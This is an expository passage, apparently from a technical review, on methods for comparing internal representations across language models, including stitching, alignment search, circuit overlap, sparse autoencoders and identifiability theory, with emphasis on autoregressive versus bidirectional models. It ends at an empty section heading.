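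The second repair tests whether the models ignore the same information. For each training image, Athanasiadis and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it until the first model's activations nearly match those for the real image. They train the map on these artificial images, with the second model's response to them as the target, and then test it on real images. Suppose the first model recognises cats only by a coloured pixel that the researchers added to every cat picture. The artificial image may then be noise plus that pixel, which the second model won't classify as a cat, so a map trained on such images fails on real ones.

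They stitched this kind of pixel-dependent model to an ordinary one. With normal training images, every version of stitching, including functional latent alignment, indicated high similarity at late layers. With the artificial images, similarity quickly fell to chance level, provided the target came from the second model rather than the true labels. The second repair therefore accounted for most of the correction. It would be harder to apply to language models, since text tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually like pixels.

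Stitching GPT-2 to DistilBERT would raise further problems. GPT-2 prepares its prediction one position earlier than DistilBERT, so a map that treats every position separately would put the prediction in the wrong position. The researcher would have to check that the tokens line up, then shift the vectors by one position. If DistilBERT's early layers were instead stitched to GPT-2's late layers, the early layers would already have mixed information from later tokens into every position. With ordinary text, GPT-2's late layers could then get each next token directly from the vector they receive, and a low loss would not be evidence that the models are similar. Ending the prompt at the blank would prevent this leak.

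### Model Alignment Search

Stitching replaces the whole vector at a position. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, exchanges only the part that carries a particular piece of information, such as a count. The method learns one rotation for each model, so that this information ends up in the same few coordinates in both. An exchange from model $j$ to model $i$ then works as follows:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = Q_i^{-1}\left[(I - D)\,Q_i h_i + D\,Q_j h_j\right]$$

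Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two models' activation vectors, $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ are their rotations (each with a scaling factor), and $D$ selects the coordinates to exchange.

Grant's main examples are small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a single vector forward. In the basic task, a network receives between 1 and 20 item tokens and then a trigger token, and has to produce one response token for every item. Suppose that network $i$ has received two items and network $j$ has received five. If the rotations put the count in the first coordinate, the exchange might look like this:

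1. Rotating gives (2, 0.7) for network $i$ and (5, −1.3) for network $j$.
2. Replacing the first coordinate of $i$ with that of $j$ gives (5, 0.7).
3. Rotating back gives a vector that network $i$ can use, and the network continues from there.
4. After the trigger, network $i$ should produce five responses, although it received only two items.

The real networks have 128 coordinates, and as few as four were enough to transfer the behaviour. Training adjusts the rotations so that such exchanges work in both directions and within each network. The exchanges within a network make the rotations less likely to include information that the network doesn't use. The score is the share of new exchanges after which the model gets every predictable token right. Grant reports it for the worse of the two directions.

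The case study compares networks trained on different number tasks. One network produces as many responses as there were items, a second produces the remainder after dividing that number by 4, and a third rounds it to the nearest multiple of 3. If network $i$ in the example is the remainder network, a transferred count of five should lead to one response. Grant could successfully exchange the count as a single variable within each of these networks. Exchanges between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so the networks seem to encode numbers differently. Part of the drop could also come from missing information. If the remainder network stores only the remainder, it has no full count to transfer, which lowers the score for the worse direction.

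Ordinary stitching was a much easier test to pass. Between two networks trained on the basic task, it worked almost perfectly even with a map of rank 2, which can transmit only two independent directions. A stitching map can draw on information that the first model contains but doesn't use, and it needs only one workable vector for each answer. Model Alignment Search also scales better, since comparing ten models takes ten rotations instead of 90 one-way maps.

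Grant also compared the recurrent networks with small transformers on the basic task. CKA and RSA suggested some similarity between their hidden states, but few exchanges worked. Earlier research had found that the transformers recompute the count from the previous tokens at every step instead of storing it in one vector, so changing the vector at one position doesn't change the count they use later. The recurrent networks and transformers therefore use different methods, but a failed exchange alone doesn't show whether two models differ in method or only in how they encode the same number. An exchange between GPT-2 and DistilBERT could similarly fail if they kept the information at different positions.

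### Interventions outside the natural range

Exchanging part of a vector can also create a combination that the model never computes on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose all of a model's natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin, so it falls outside the circle. They prove that exchanging coordinates eventually has this effect for almost any shape, apart from boxes aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common intervention methods produce unnatural activations in practice.

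Such activations are harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect the later layers. They can be misleading if they trigger a pathway that is normally inactive. The model may then give the expected answer through that pathway, and the researcher would wrongly take this as confirmation. The model may also behave differently in situations that the experiment doesn't cover. An unnatural activation can show that a model is able to use some information, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally does.

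Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the new vectors close to natural ones with the same content. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made the activations more natural without lowering the success rate of the exchanges. Researchers comparing models could use the same safeguard and report how far the inserted activations are from natural ones.

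### Transferring activations between large models

Cárdenas Piepereit, whose CKA comparison included FLAN-T5, also tested whether large models of different designs can use each other's activations. The study drew pairs from three autoregressive models (Qwen2 0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B) and the bidirectional encoder of FLAN-T5. For each pair, it trained a small neural network to convert the source model's middle-layer activations into the target's.

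A retrieval test used 20 new questions. A retrieval was successful if the converted activations for a question were closer to the target model's activations for that question than to those for any of the other 19. Random guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time.

The second test inserted the converted activations into the target model while it processed the neutral prompt "Answer:". The target then generated 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the target's activations for this generated text were closest to those for the original question. Each pair of models had 30 trials, from ten questions and three random seeds. A control condition inserted the activations for a wrong question.

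| Source and target | Retrieval | Insertion | Insertion, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Only one of the three pairs passed the insertion test, with 7 successes in 30 trials and a corrected p-value of 0.047. This is weak evidence, because the three trials for each question are unlikely to be fully independent. The outputs counted as successes also matched the questions only loosely. For example, after receiving the activations for a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

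Similarity scores only partly predicted these results. FLAN-T5's low CKA with the other models was consistent with its chance-level retrieval, but the nearest-neighbour scores did not set FLAN-T5 apart. Neither CKA nor retrieval showed which autoregressive pair would pass the insertion test, and retrieval was highest for a pair that failed. Three insertion pairs and one bidirectional model are too few to establish how similarity and transfer are related in general. FLAN-T5 also differs from the other models in much more than its attention mask.

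### Circuit overlap

Researchers can find a circuit in each model and compare the circuits instead of exchanging activations. They usually describe a circuit as a set of edges, each connecting one component's output to a later component's input. Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers of 12 heads like the smallest GPT-2, has 11,467 edges by one way of counting.

Ablating every edge separately would be slow, so many studies estimate the effects with attribution scores. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is:

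$$s(u \to v) \approx \left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \Delta\ell}{\partial x_v}$$

The first factor is the change in $u$'s output when the researcher corrupts the prompt. The second is the sensitivity of the logit difference $\Delta\ell$ to small changes in $v$'s input. Their product estimates how much the logit difference would change if only this edge carried the corrupted activations. One run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to score all edges. A refined version averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. The researcher then averages the scores over many examples and keeps the edges with the largest effects.

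The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is Jaccard similarity, applied here to edges instead of neighbours:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

This measure has its own chance level. If two circuits each contain a random fraction $f$ of all edges, their expected overlap is roughly $f/(2-f)$, which is 0.03 for circuits with 5 percent of the edges and 0.33 for circuits with half of them. Differences in size also limit the score, so if one circuit contains the other and is twice as large, the overlap is only 0.5.

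Head 3 in layer 4 of one model has no particular relation to head 3 in layer 4 of an independently trained model, so counting shared edges makes sense only within one model or between a model and its descendants, such as Qwen2.5 and Dream. To compare GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a researcher must first decide which components correspond, as Haskins and Adams did before weighting the matches by each component's influence on the output.

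Rai and colleagues, whose circuits often failed on other variants of the same task, also measured how many edges those circuits shared within one model. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's variant, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did. An overlap of about 0.55 therefore gives little indication of whether one circuit will work on the other's variant. These results also provide a baseline for comparing models, since an overlap of 0.5 between two different models would be no lower than what rewording a prompt can produce in a single model.

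Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, changed even less about the task. Five Pythia models had to continue a sequence of random words by copying from its earlier occurrence. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They found three circuits per condition, each from a new sample of words. The last column of the table is the overlap expected by chance, calculated with the formula above:

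| Model | Edges in circuit | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Pythia 410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Pythia 1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

In the largest model, repeating the search for the same task and frequency band gave an overlap of only 0.39. Circuits of equal size with this overlap share just over half of their edges. Changing the frequency band made little further difference.

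The circuits nevertheless seemed to carry out the same computation. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges that most bands had in common recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. Edges that appeared in only one band were not specialised for it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to the ones shared by all bands, accuracy on the other bands improved 81 to 97 percent as much as accuracy on the edges' own band. To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to switch between two rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

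The two studies are compatible, since Rai and colleagues varied the prompts in ways that may require different steps. Rai and colleagues also found circuits using attribution scores, while Bayat Makou and colleagues removed edges one at a time and kept an edge only if removing it changed the output enough. On the copying task, circuits from attribution scores recovered 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of the models above 160M parameters, while edge-by-edge circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 percent. Some of the failed transfers in Rai and colleagues' study could therefore come from incomplete circuits.

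A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly researchers test it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this lenient test can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the selected connections. A comparison between two models should use the same test for both.

### Why several circuits can fit one behaviour

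Redundancy is one reason why a search can return different circuits. If a model has two pathways that can each deliver the answer alone, a search that removes edges one at a time might test the first pathway and discard it because the output barely changes. The second pathway then becomes essential and stays. If the search starts with the second pathway, it keeps the first instead. If the two resulting circuits have eight edges in common and each pathway adds two more, they share 8 of 12 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.67, although they come from the same model and the same behaviour. Small differences between prompts can change which pathway the search keeps.

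Language models have backup components. In several studies that Bayat Makou and colleagues review, other attention heads contributed more after researchers ablated an important one. An edge can therefore matter to the intact model even if ablating it has little effect.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that each gave perfect answers on its own.

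Each circuit also had 536 possible interpretations on average. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These have different intermediate steps, but the neurons' activations can be consistent with both. Interventions didn't identify a single interpretation either. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by exchanging activations, as in Model Alignment Search but within one network, and both passed perfectly at several locations.

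The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. It fell as networks had to learn more logic functions at once, up to about four. Language models learn far more tasks than that, which might reduce the number of interpretations, but they are also vastly larger, and nobody can list all their circuits.

A difference between one circuit from GPT-2 and one from DistilBERT is therefore weak evidence that the models work differently. It would be better to repeat the search several times in each model, keep the parts that recur, and check whether circuits differ more between the models than between searches of the same model.

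### Matching features with sparse autoencoders

Components may also be the wrong units to match, since one attention head or neuron can take part in several computations. The features that sparse autoencoders recover are smaller units. An autoencoder computes the features $f(x)$ from an activation vector $x$ and then reconstructs the vector from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)\,W_d + b_d$$

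The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ convert to and from features, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constants, and $\sigma$ sets the weak features to zero. A researcher can train one autoencoder on each model, run both models on the same text and find the best match in model B for each feature $i$ of model A:

$$\text{match}(i) = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\left(f_i^A,\ f_j^B\right)$$

A feature that is active on numerals in both models would score close to 1, even if the models store it in different directions. But each score is the highest among thousands of candidates, so it needs calibrating against shuffled data, as does the best score among many layer pairs. It also needs a ceiling, such as the score between two autoencoders trained on the same model.

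Chen and colleagues moved features between models instead of matching them afterwards. They converted the larger model's activations into the smaller model's with a stitching map, applied the smaller model's autoencoder and converted the result back. The transferred autoencoder did better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. Starting from the transferred autoencoder cut the computation needed to train one for the larger Pythia model by 30 to 50 percent, which suggests that many of its features were already nearly right. Directions that make Gemma 2 2B answer in a particular language worked well for some languages and poorly for others when transferred to Gemma 2 9B.

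Feature matching between GPT-2 and DistilBERT would need the same one-position shift as stitching. Without that shift, a GPT-2 feature for "a numeral comes next" would correlate poorly with its DistilBERT counterpart even if the two had the same function.

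## Whether equal behaviour requires similar representations

There is a theorem that two models with exactly equal output probabilities have similar representations in their last layer. Autoregressive and bidirectional models don't meet this condition, and even models that nearly meet it can have very different representations.

### Linear identifiability

The theorem covers models that compute their probabilities as follows:

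$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y')\right)}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the model's final vector at the position it predicts from, and $g(y)$ is the output vector of token $y$. The dot product of $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ is the token's logit. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) names both GPT-2 and BERT as members of this class.

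The theorem also needs a diversity condition, which requires the final vectors and the output vectors each to point in enough different directions to span the whole space. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 output vectors in 768 dimensions, so the condition is easy to satisfy.

The proof is short. Choose a reference token $y_0$ and compare the other tokens with it:

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\left(g(y)-g(y_0)\right)$$

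If a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, has the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. Now take as many tokens as the vectors have dimensions, and make the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ the columns of a matrix $L$, with $L'$ for the second model. Then:

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top}L'^\top$$

Diversity guarantees that some choice of tokens makes $L$ invertible. A single invertible matrix $A$ therefore converts the second model's final vectors into the first model's, for every input. Researchers call this linear identifiability.

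Experiments with autoregressive models broadly support the theorem. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) tested models up to the size of the largest GPT-2 and found that their representations became more linearly similar as the models and datasets grew. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) also reports excellent linear alignment between pairs of GPT-type models.

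Even so, the theorem doesn't imply a high CKA. The matrix $A$ may stretch some directions much more than others, provided the output vectors shrink to compensate. As shown earlier, such stretching can lower CKA almost to zero while CCA stays at 1, so two models with identical outputs could have a very low CKA.

### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained models almost never have exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar representations. Even when the KL divergence between two models, averaged over inputs, is arbitrarily small, some pairs have final vectors that no linear map can bring close together.

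Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions:

1. Give every class an output vector of the same length, so that the vectors look like the spokes of a wheel. Place the final vector of each input closest to the spoke of its correct class.
2. Build a second model by shuffling the spokes. Move each cluster of inputs along with its spoke, keeping the same angle between them.
3. Lengthen the spokes in both models without moving the final vectors.

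Longer spokes make both models more confident in the same correct answers, so their probabilities converge. But the clusters remain in a different order around the wheel. A linear map can rotate, stretch or mirror the wheel, but it can't put the clusters in any order it likes. In a simulation of this construction, the KL divergence nearly vanished while CCA stayed close to zero:

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | CCA |
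|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This is possible because the KL divergence gives little weight to improbable answers. Suppose two models continue "1, 2, 3" with "4" 99.8 percent of the time. One gives nearly all the remaining probability to "5" and only one in a million to "3", and the other does the reverse. Their KL divergence is only about 0.015. But "5" is about 2,000 times as likely as "3" in the first model, and "3" is about 2,000 times as likely as "5" in the second. The final vectors have to encode this difference, even though it hardly affects what the models write. Next-token prediction is often like this, since only a few continuations may be plausible.

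Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in real networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. They gave the networks two-dimensional final vectors so that they could plot the clusters. The truck cluster lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two runs had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the CCA between them was only 0.55.

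The experiment shows that two networks can perform equally well and have different representations, but the KL divergence between these networks was about 1.13, so their probabilities were far from equal. Only the constructed models combine nearly equal probabilities with different representations. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, so the order of the clusters may matter less in a language model with hundreds of dimensions.

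### Distances that do constrain the representations

A distance that gives improbable answers more weight can rule out such cases. Nielsen and colleagues proposed the log-likelihood variance distance, which compares log-probabilities. One of its main terms is:

$$\max_{y}\ \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}$$

Here $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log-probability of $y$ relative to the reference token. The term is small only if the log-probability of every token considered, including very improbable ones, varies across inputs in the same way in both models. Other terms apply the same idea to the reference token and to variation across tokens.

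If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is about 0.00065 for 768 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks had a distance of about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be useful even in two dimensions.

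The distance may still be informative outside that range. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, on an artificial classification task. Wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations. This fits the earlier finding that larger language models are more linearly similar.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this distance with a simpler one, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits:

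$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\left\|u(x)-u'(x)\right\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{CCA} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

The vectors $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ contain the logits, shifted to average zero. The number of dimensions is $m$, and $\mu_m$ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of their $m$ main directions. If the logits hardly vary along one of these directions, $\mu_m$ is tiny and the guarantee is weak.

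A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability falls below some floor $\tau$:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of the KL divergence more than 23 million. Real models give most tokens much lower probabilities, so the factor would be even larger, and the limit is useless in practice.

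This matters for distillation, where the student usually learns by minimising a KL divergence. The 2026 study trained image-type classifiers to imitate a teacher, some by KL divergence and others by logit distance:

| Data | Student minimised | Student's accuracy | CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.580 |
| | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
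| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.515 |
| | Squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.763 |

On the synthetic data, both students were as accurate as the teacher, but only the second had nearly the same representation. In a third experiment, the teacher's final vectors contained information about 33 attributes of birds, such as the colour of the crest. Linear classifiers recovered these attributes from the KL-trained students with accuracy only slightly above the 3 percent expected by chance.

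Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is therefore a weaker reason to expect similar internals than it first appears. When a teacher and student language model do have similar internals, the cause may be that the student started with weights copied from the teacher, or that its training loss also compared the two models' hidden activations.

### Autoregressive and bidirectional models on one task

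The theorem requires the two models to have the same tokens to choose from and the same number of dimensions, but not the same architecture, so it could cover a pair in which only one model has a causal mask. However, it also assumes that both models estimate the same probabilities. Autoregressive and bidirectional models don't, because only the bidirectional one uses the text to the right, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

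Ending the prompt at the blank removes this difference, because both models then estimate the probability of the answer given the same text. Their probabilities can then be equal but need not be, and experiments rarely test whether they are. Two models can agree on every top answer and still rank the other tokens differently, as in the example with "5" and "3".

A narrow task also determines much less of the representation. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) showed in *All or None* that without the diversity condition, equal probabilities fix only the part of each final vector that affects the output, and only up to a linear map. The rest of the vector can differ between models in any way, including nonlinearly.

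If two models are compared only on the relative probabilities of ten numerals, a match constrains at most nine of the representation's 768 dimensions, because ten output vectors have only nine independent differences. The usual logit difference compares two tokens, so it constrains only one dimension. A similarity score over all 768 dimensions could therefore be low even if the models agreed perfectly on the task. Matching probabilities across the entire vocabulary would constrain far more dimensions.

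The proof also assumes a shared vocabulary, which GPT-2 and DistilBERT don't have. Marconato and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for the tokens that two models have in common, but they haven't proved it. They do drop the requirement of equal dimensions, so the theory covers models of different widths.

All of these results concern the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) note that extending them to earlier layers is an open problem. No similar theorem therefore covers comparisons of attention heads or middle layers, even between two GPT-2 models.

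### Hidden layers in linear networks

For very simple networks, the freedom in the hidden layer can be calculated exactly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them:

$$h = W_1 x, \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 h$$

An analysis of every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible found that networks can compute the same function with different representations, and different functions with similar representations.

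Suppose a network receives two numbers and has to output the first. Its hidden layer could hold only the first number, or it could hold the first number and 100 times the second, with an output weight of zero on the second. The outputs are identical, but with the second option, distances between inputs in the hidden layer depend almost entirely on the second number, which is irrelevant to the task. Conversely, two networks could both hold the two numbers unchanged but compute different functions, with one outputting the first number and the other the second.

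Braun and colleagues gave another example of the first kind of separation. They trained a network to place items in a hierarchy, then found weights that still solved the task but arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant.

Some solutions have task-agnostic representations, meaning that the similarities between inputs depend on the particular weights and not only on the task. Other solutions are task-specific, meaning that the training data completely determine the dot products between hidden vectors, which CKA and some versions of RSA compare. These task-specific solutions keep the weights, or the hidden activations and output weights, as small as possible.

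This distinction affects how to interpret a similarity score. When Braun and colleagues gradually changed the weights while keeping the outputs the same, RSA scores involving a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably, while scores between task-specific networks stayed constant. But the two kinds of task-specific solution have different tables of dot products, so the RSA score between them was imperfect even when they computed the same function. Linear predictivity also depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched.

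Real networks often do have representations that reflect their task, so something must narrow the choice. Good performance on new data doesn't, according to the analysis, and neither does robustness to noise in the input. Task-agnostic solutions can do equally well on both. Robustness to noise in the weights does narrow it. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss on $P$ training examples is:

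$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 + c\right)$$

Here $X$ contains the training inputs, and $c$ doesn't depend on the choice of solution. Noise in the output weights multiplies the hidden activations, so large activations amplify it. Large output weights likewise amplify noise in the first layer. A hidden unit that carries 100 times an irrelevant number is harmless only if its output weight is exactly zero. All solutions that minimise this loss are task-specific.

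Braun and colleagues checked the main ideas in nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits. They again reshaped the hidden layer, this time into a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted class in the training set. They also expanded trained networks without changing their outputs, for example by duplicating neurons or adding neurons that had no effect. Most of these expanded networks lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

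They suggest that training methods which favour small weights could push different networks towards similar representations for the same reason. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which are much deeper and nonlinear. Even if it does apply, the task-specific representation depends on the inputs and targets used in training. Next-token prediction and filling in blanks turn the same text into different inputs and targets, so favouring small weights could lead the two kinds of model to different representations.

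### Whole representations and single tasks

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, whereas Braun and colleagues found networks with the same representation and different functions. These results seem to conflict because the two papers define function differently. For Braun and colleagues, function is the output that a network actually produces. In the usable-information paper, it is what a suitable output layer could produce from the representation. Two networks that hold the same pair of numbers are functionally similar in this second sense, whichever number each one outputs.

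In its basic form, the result uses conditional mutual information, written $I$. Two representations $R$ and $S$ are functionally similar on a task with answer $Y$ if neither adds anything about $Y$ once the other is known:

$$I(Y; R \mid S) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y; S \mid R) = 0$$

Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input $X$ in place of $Y$. Similarity on a detailed task carries over to coarser ones. For example, if two representations contain the same information about the next numeral, they also contain the same information about whether it is odd or even. Any answer that can be computed from the input is a coarser version of it, so two representations with the same information about the whole input support all the same tasks.

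Two models can be functionally similar on a task without having similar representations. For example, they could contain the same information about the next numeral but retain different information about the filler words in the prompt. Similarly, a bidirectional model that keeps information about text on the right could differ from an autoregressive model in its representations without differing on a task that needs only the left context. However, a failure on a single task is enough to show that two representations don't contain the same information.

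These definitions require exact equality and allow unlimited computation to extract the information. The practical version limits the predictor to a chosen family, such as linear classifiers. The usable information in a representation is then how much it lowers the best loss a predictor in that family can achieve.

Whether two representations count as similar therefore depends on the family of maps allowed between them. Two models might store the same number in forms that a small neural network could convert into each other but no linear map could. Their representations would be equivalent if the family includes such networks, but different if it contains only linear maps. The proof also assumes exact equality, which a high CKA does not establish.

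### Imitating one kind of attention with the other

Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, show that autoregressive and bidirectional transformers can each reproduce the other's final vectors exactly, given enough padding tokens, which carry no text and only provide extra positions for computation. With that padding, the difference in attention mask does not prevent equal behaviour.

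A causal transformer can simulate an unmasked one by using blocks of padding tokens, one for each layer of the original. Each block computes its layer from the block before it, so every position it needs is to the left, where the causal mask allows attention.

The reverse imitation gives each token its own block. The block for the fifth token, for instance, has to work out that token's vector from the first five tokens alone, although nothing in the architecture hides the rest. For a text of $N$ tokens and an original with $L$ layers, the constructions need:

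| | Causal imitates unmasked | Unmasked imitates causal |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | $L$ | $2L+1$ |
| Padding tokens | $L(N-1)$ | $N(N-1)$ |
| Padding for 12 layers and 20 tokens | 228 | 380 |
| Padding for 12 layers and 1,000 tokens | 11,988 | 999,000 |

So with enough padding, transformers with and without a mask can both do all of these computations, but imitation can take a great deal of padding, especially for the transformer without a mask. GPT-2 and BERT normally run without such padding, so the constructions don't show that either could imitate the other at its actual size. The constructions also rely on special position codes, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. The amounts of padding are upper limits, and Svete and Sabharwal note that a better construction might reduce the quadratic padding and that a more flexible form of attention would.

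The constructions also give a concrete example of equal outputs with different internals. The causal transformer built to imitate the original ends with the same final vectors, but it computes the intermediate steps at different positions. Comparing the two models' middle layers token by token could therefore show little similarity.

When models generate text in several steps, a difference in how much computation they need can become a difference in what they can do. Svete and Sabharwal compared idealised masked diffusion models with autoregressive models that write out intermediate reasoning. Some problems require keeping track of a changing state, such as where each item ends up after a long series of swaps. The diffusion models can solve these in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the autoregressive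 models can't solve all of them that quickly. If the number of steps is tightly limited, the two kinds of model may therefore be unable to perform equally on such tasks, whatever their representations.

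## How information changes from layer to layer in each kind of model

Theory places few limits on the hidden layers of a language model, so researchers need experiments to find out how autoregressive and bidirectional models differ there. Most of these experiments examine whole layers on ordinary text, not the components that carry out one task. They vary considerably in how well they separate the effect of the training objective from other differences between the models.

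### Losing and rebuilding the current token

One of the oldest of these studies is also one of the best controlled. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained a small transformer with six layers on three objectives: predicting the next token, filling in blanks, and translating. The three versions had the same layer design, starting weights and English sentences. They differed in the context available to each token and in the use of its final vector:

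| Objective | Context for each token | Use of the final vector |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The token itself and those to its left | Predicting the next token |
| Filling in blanks | The whole sentence | Recovering the token at the same position |
| Translation | The whole sentence | Informing a second network that writes the translation |

Voita and colleagues first measured how much the vectors in each layer reveal about the input token at the same position. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated the mutual information between the token $T$ and the cluster $C$:

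$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

This is zero if every cluster contains the same mixture of tokens, and at its maximum if each cluster contains only one kind of token.

In the autoregressive model, information about the input token fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. At the position of "eat" in "Birds eat seeds in winter", the top layer has to predict "seeds", so some of the information about "eat" is no longer useful. In the masked model, the information fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. The translation model lost information more slowly and didn't recover it.

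A single position can lose information about its token and later regain it from the positions around it. No layer can contain information about the input that the layer below it lacked, but this limit applies to all positions together.

The masked model has a reason to rebuild tokens that are already in its input, because any of them could be wrong. Voita and colleagues followed BERT's training method, which selects 15 percent of the tokens for prediction, then blanks out 80 percent of those, replaces 10 percent with random tokens and leaves 10 percent unchanged. At positions with a random replacement, information about the replacement fell from layer to layer while information about the original token rose. At a blank, the vector starts with no information about the missing token, so the model only has to build that information up.

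Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so Voita and colleagues also checked how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same token, and found a very similar pattern. They used the same method to look for other information in the vectors. In the autoregressive model, information about the previous token faded as information about the next one formed. In the masked model, information about the neighbouring tokens peaked at the second layer.

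They then compared the three models using PWCCA on more than 100,000 tokens. Models with different objectives differed far more than models that differed only in their random seeds. The masked and translation models were closer to each other than to the autoregressive model. Bidirectional attention could explain this, but so could the models' targets, since the masked and translation models' vectors continue to represent the current token while the autoregressive model's vectors shift toward predicting the next one. The comparison matched vectors token by token, so in the upper layers it paired the autoregressive model's vector for predicting "seeds" with the masked model's vector for recovering "eat". Shifting one model's vectors by one position might have revealed more similarity.

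The translation model has bidirectional attention but doesn't rebuild its tokens, so bidirectional attention alone doesn't explain why the masked model does. The models also differed in how they handled rare tokens, which had an extreme influence on other tokens' vectors at every layer of the autoregressive model but not in the lower layers of the masked model. This influence disappeared when Voita and colleagues retrained the autoregressive and translation models with 10 percent of the input tokens randomly replaced, so the difference came from the damaged text in the masked model's training.

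### Comparisons of published models

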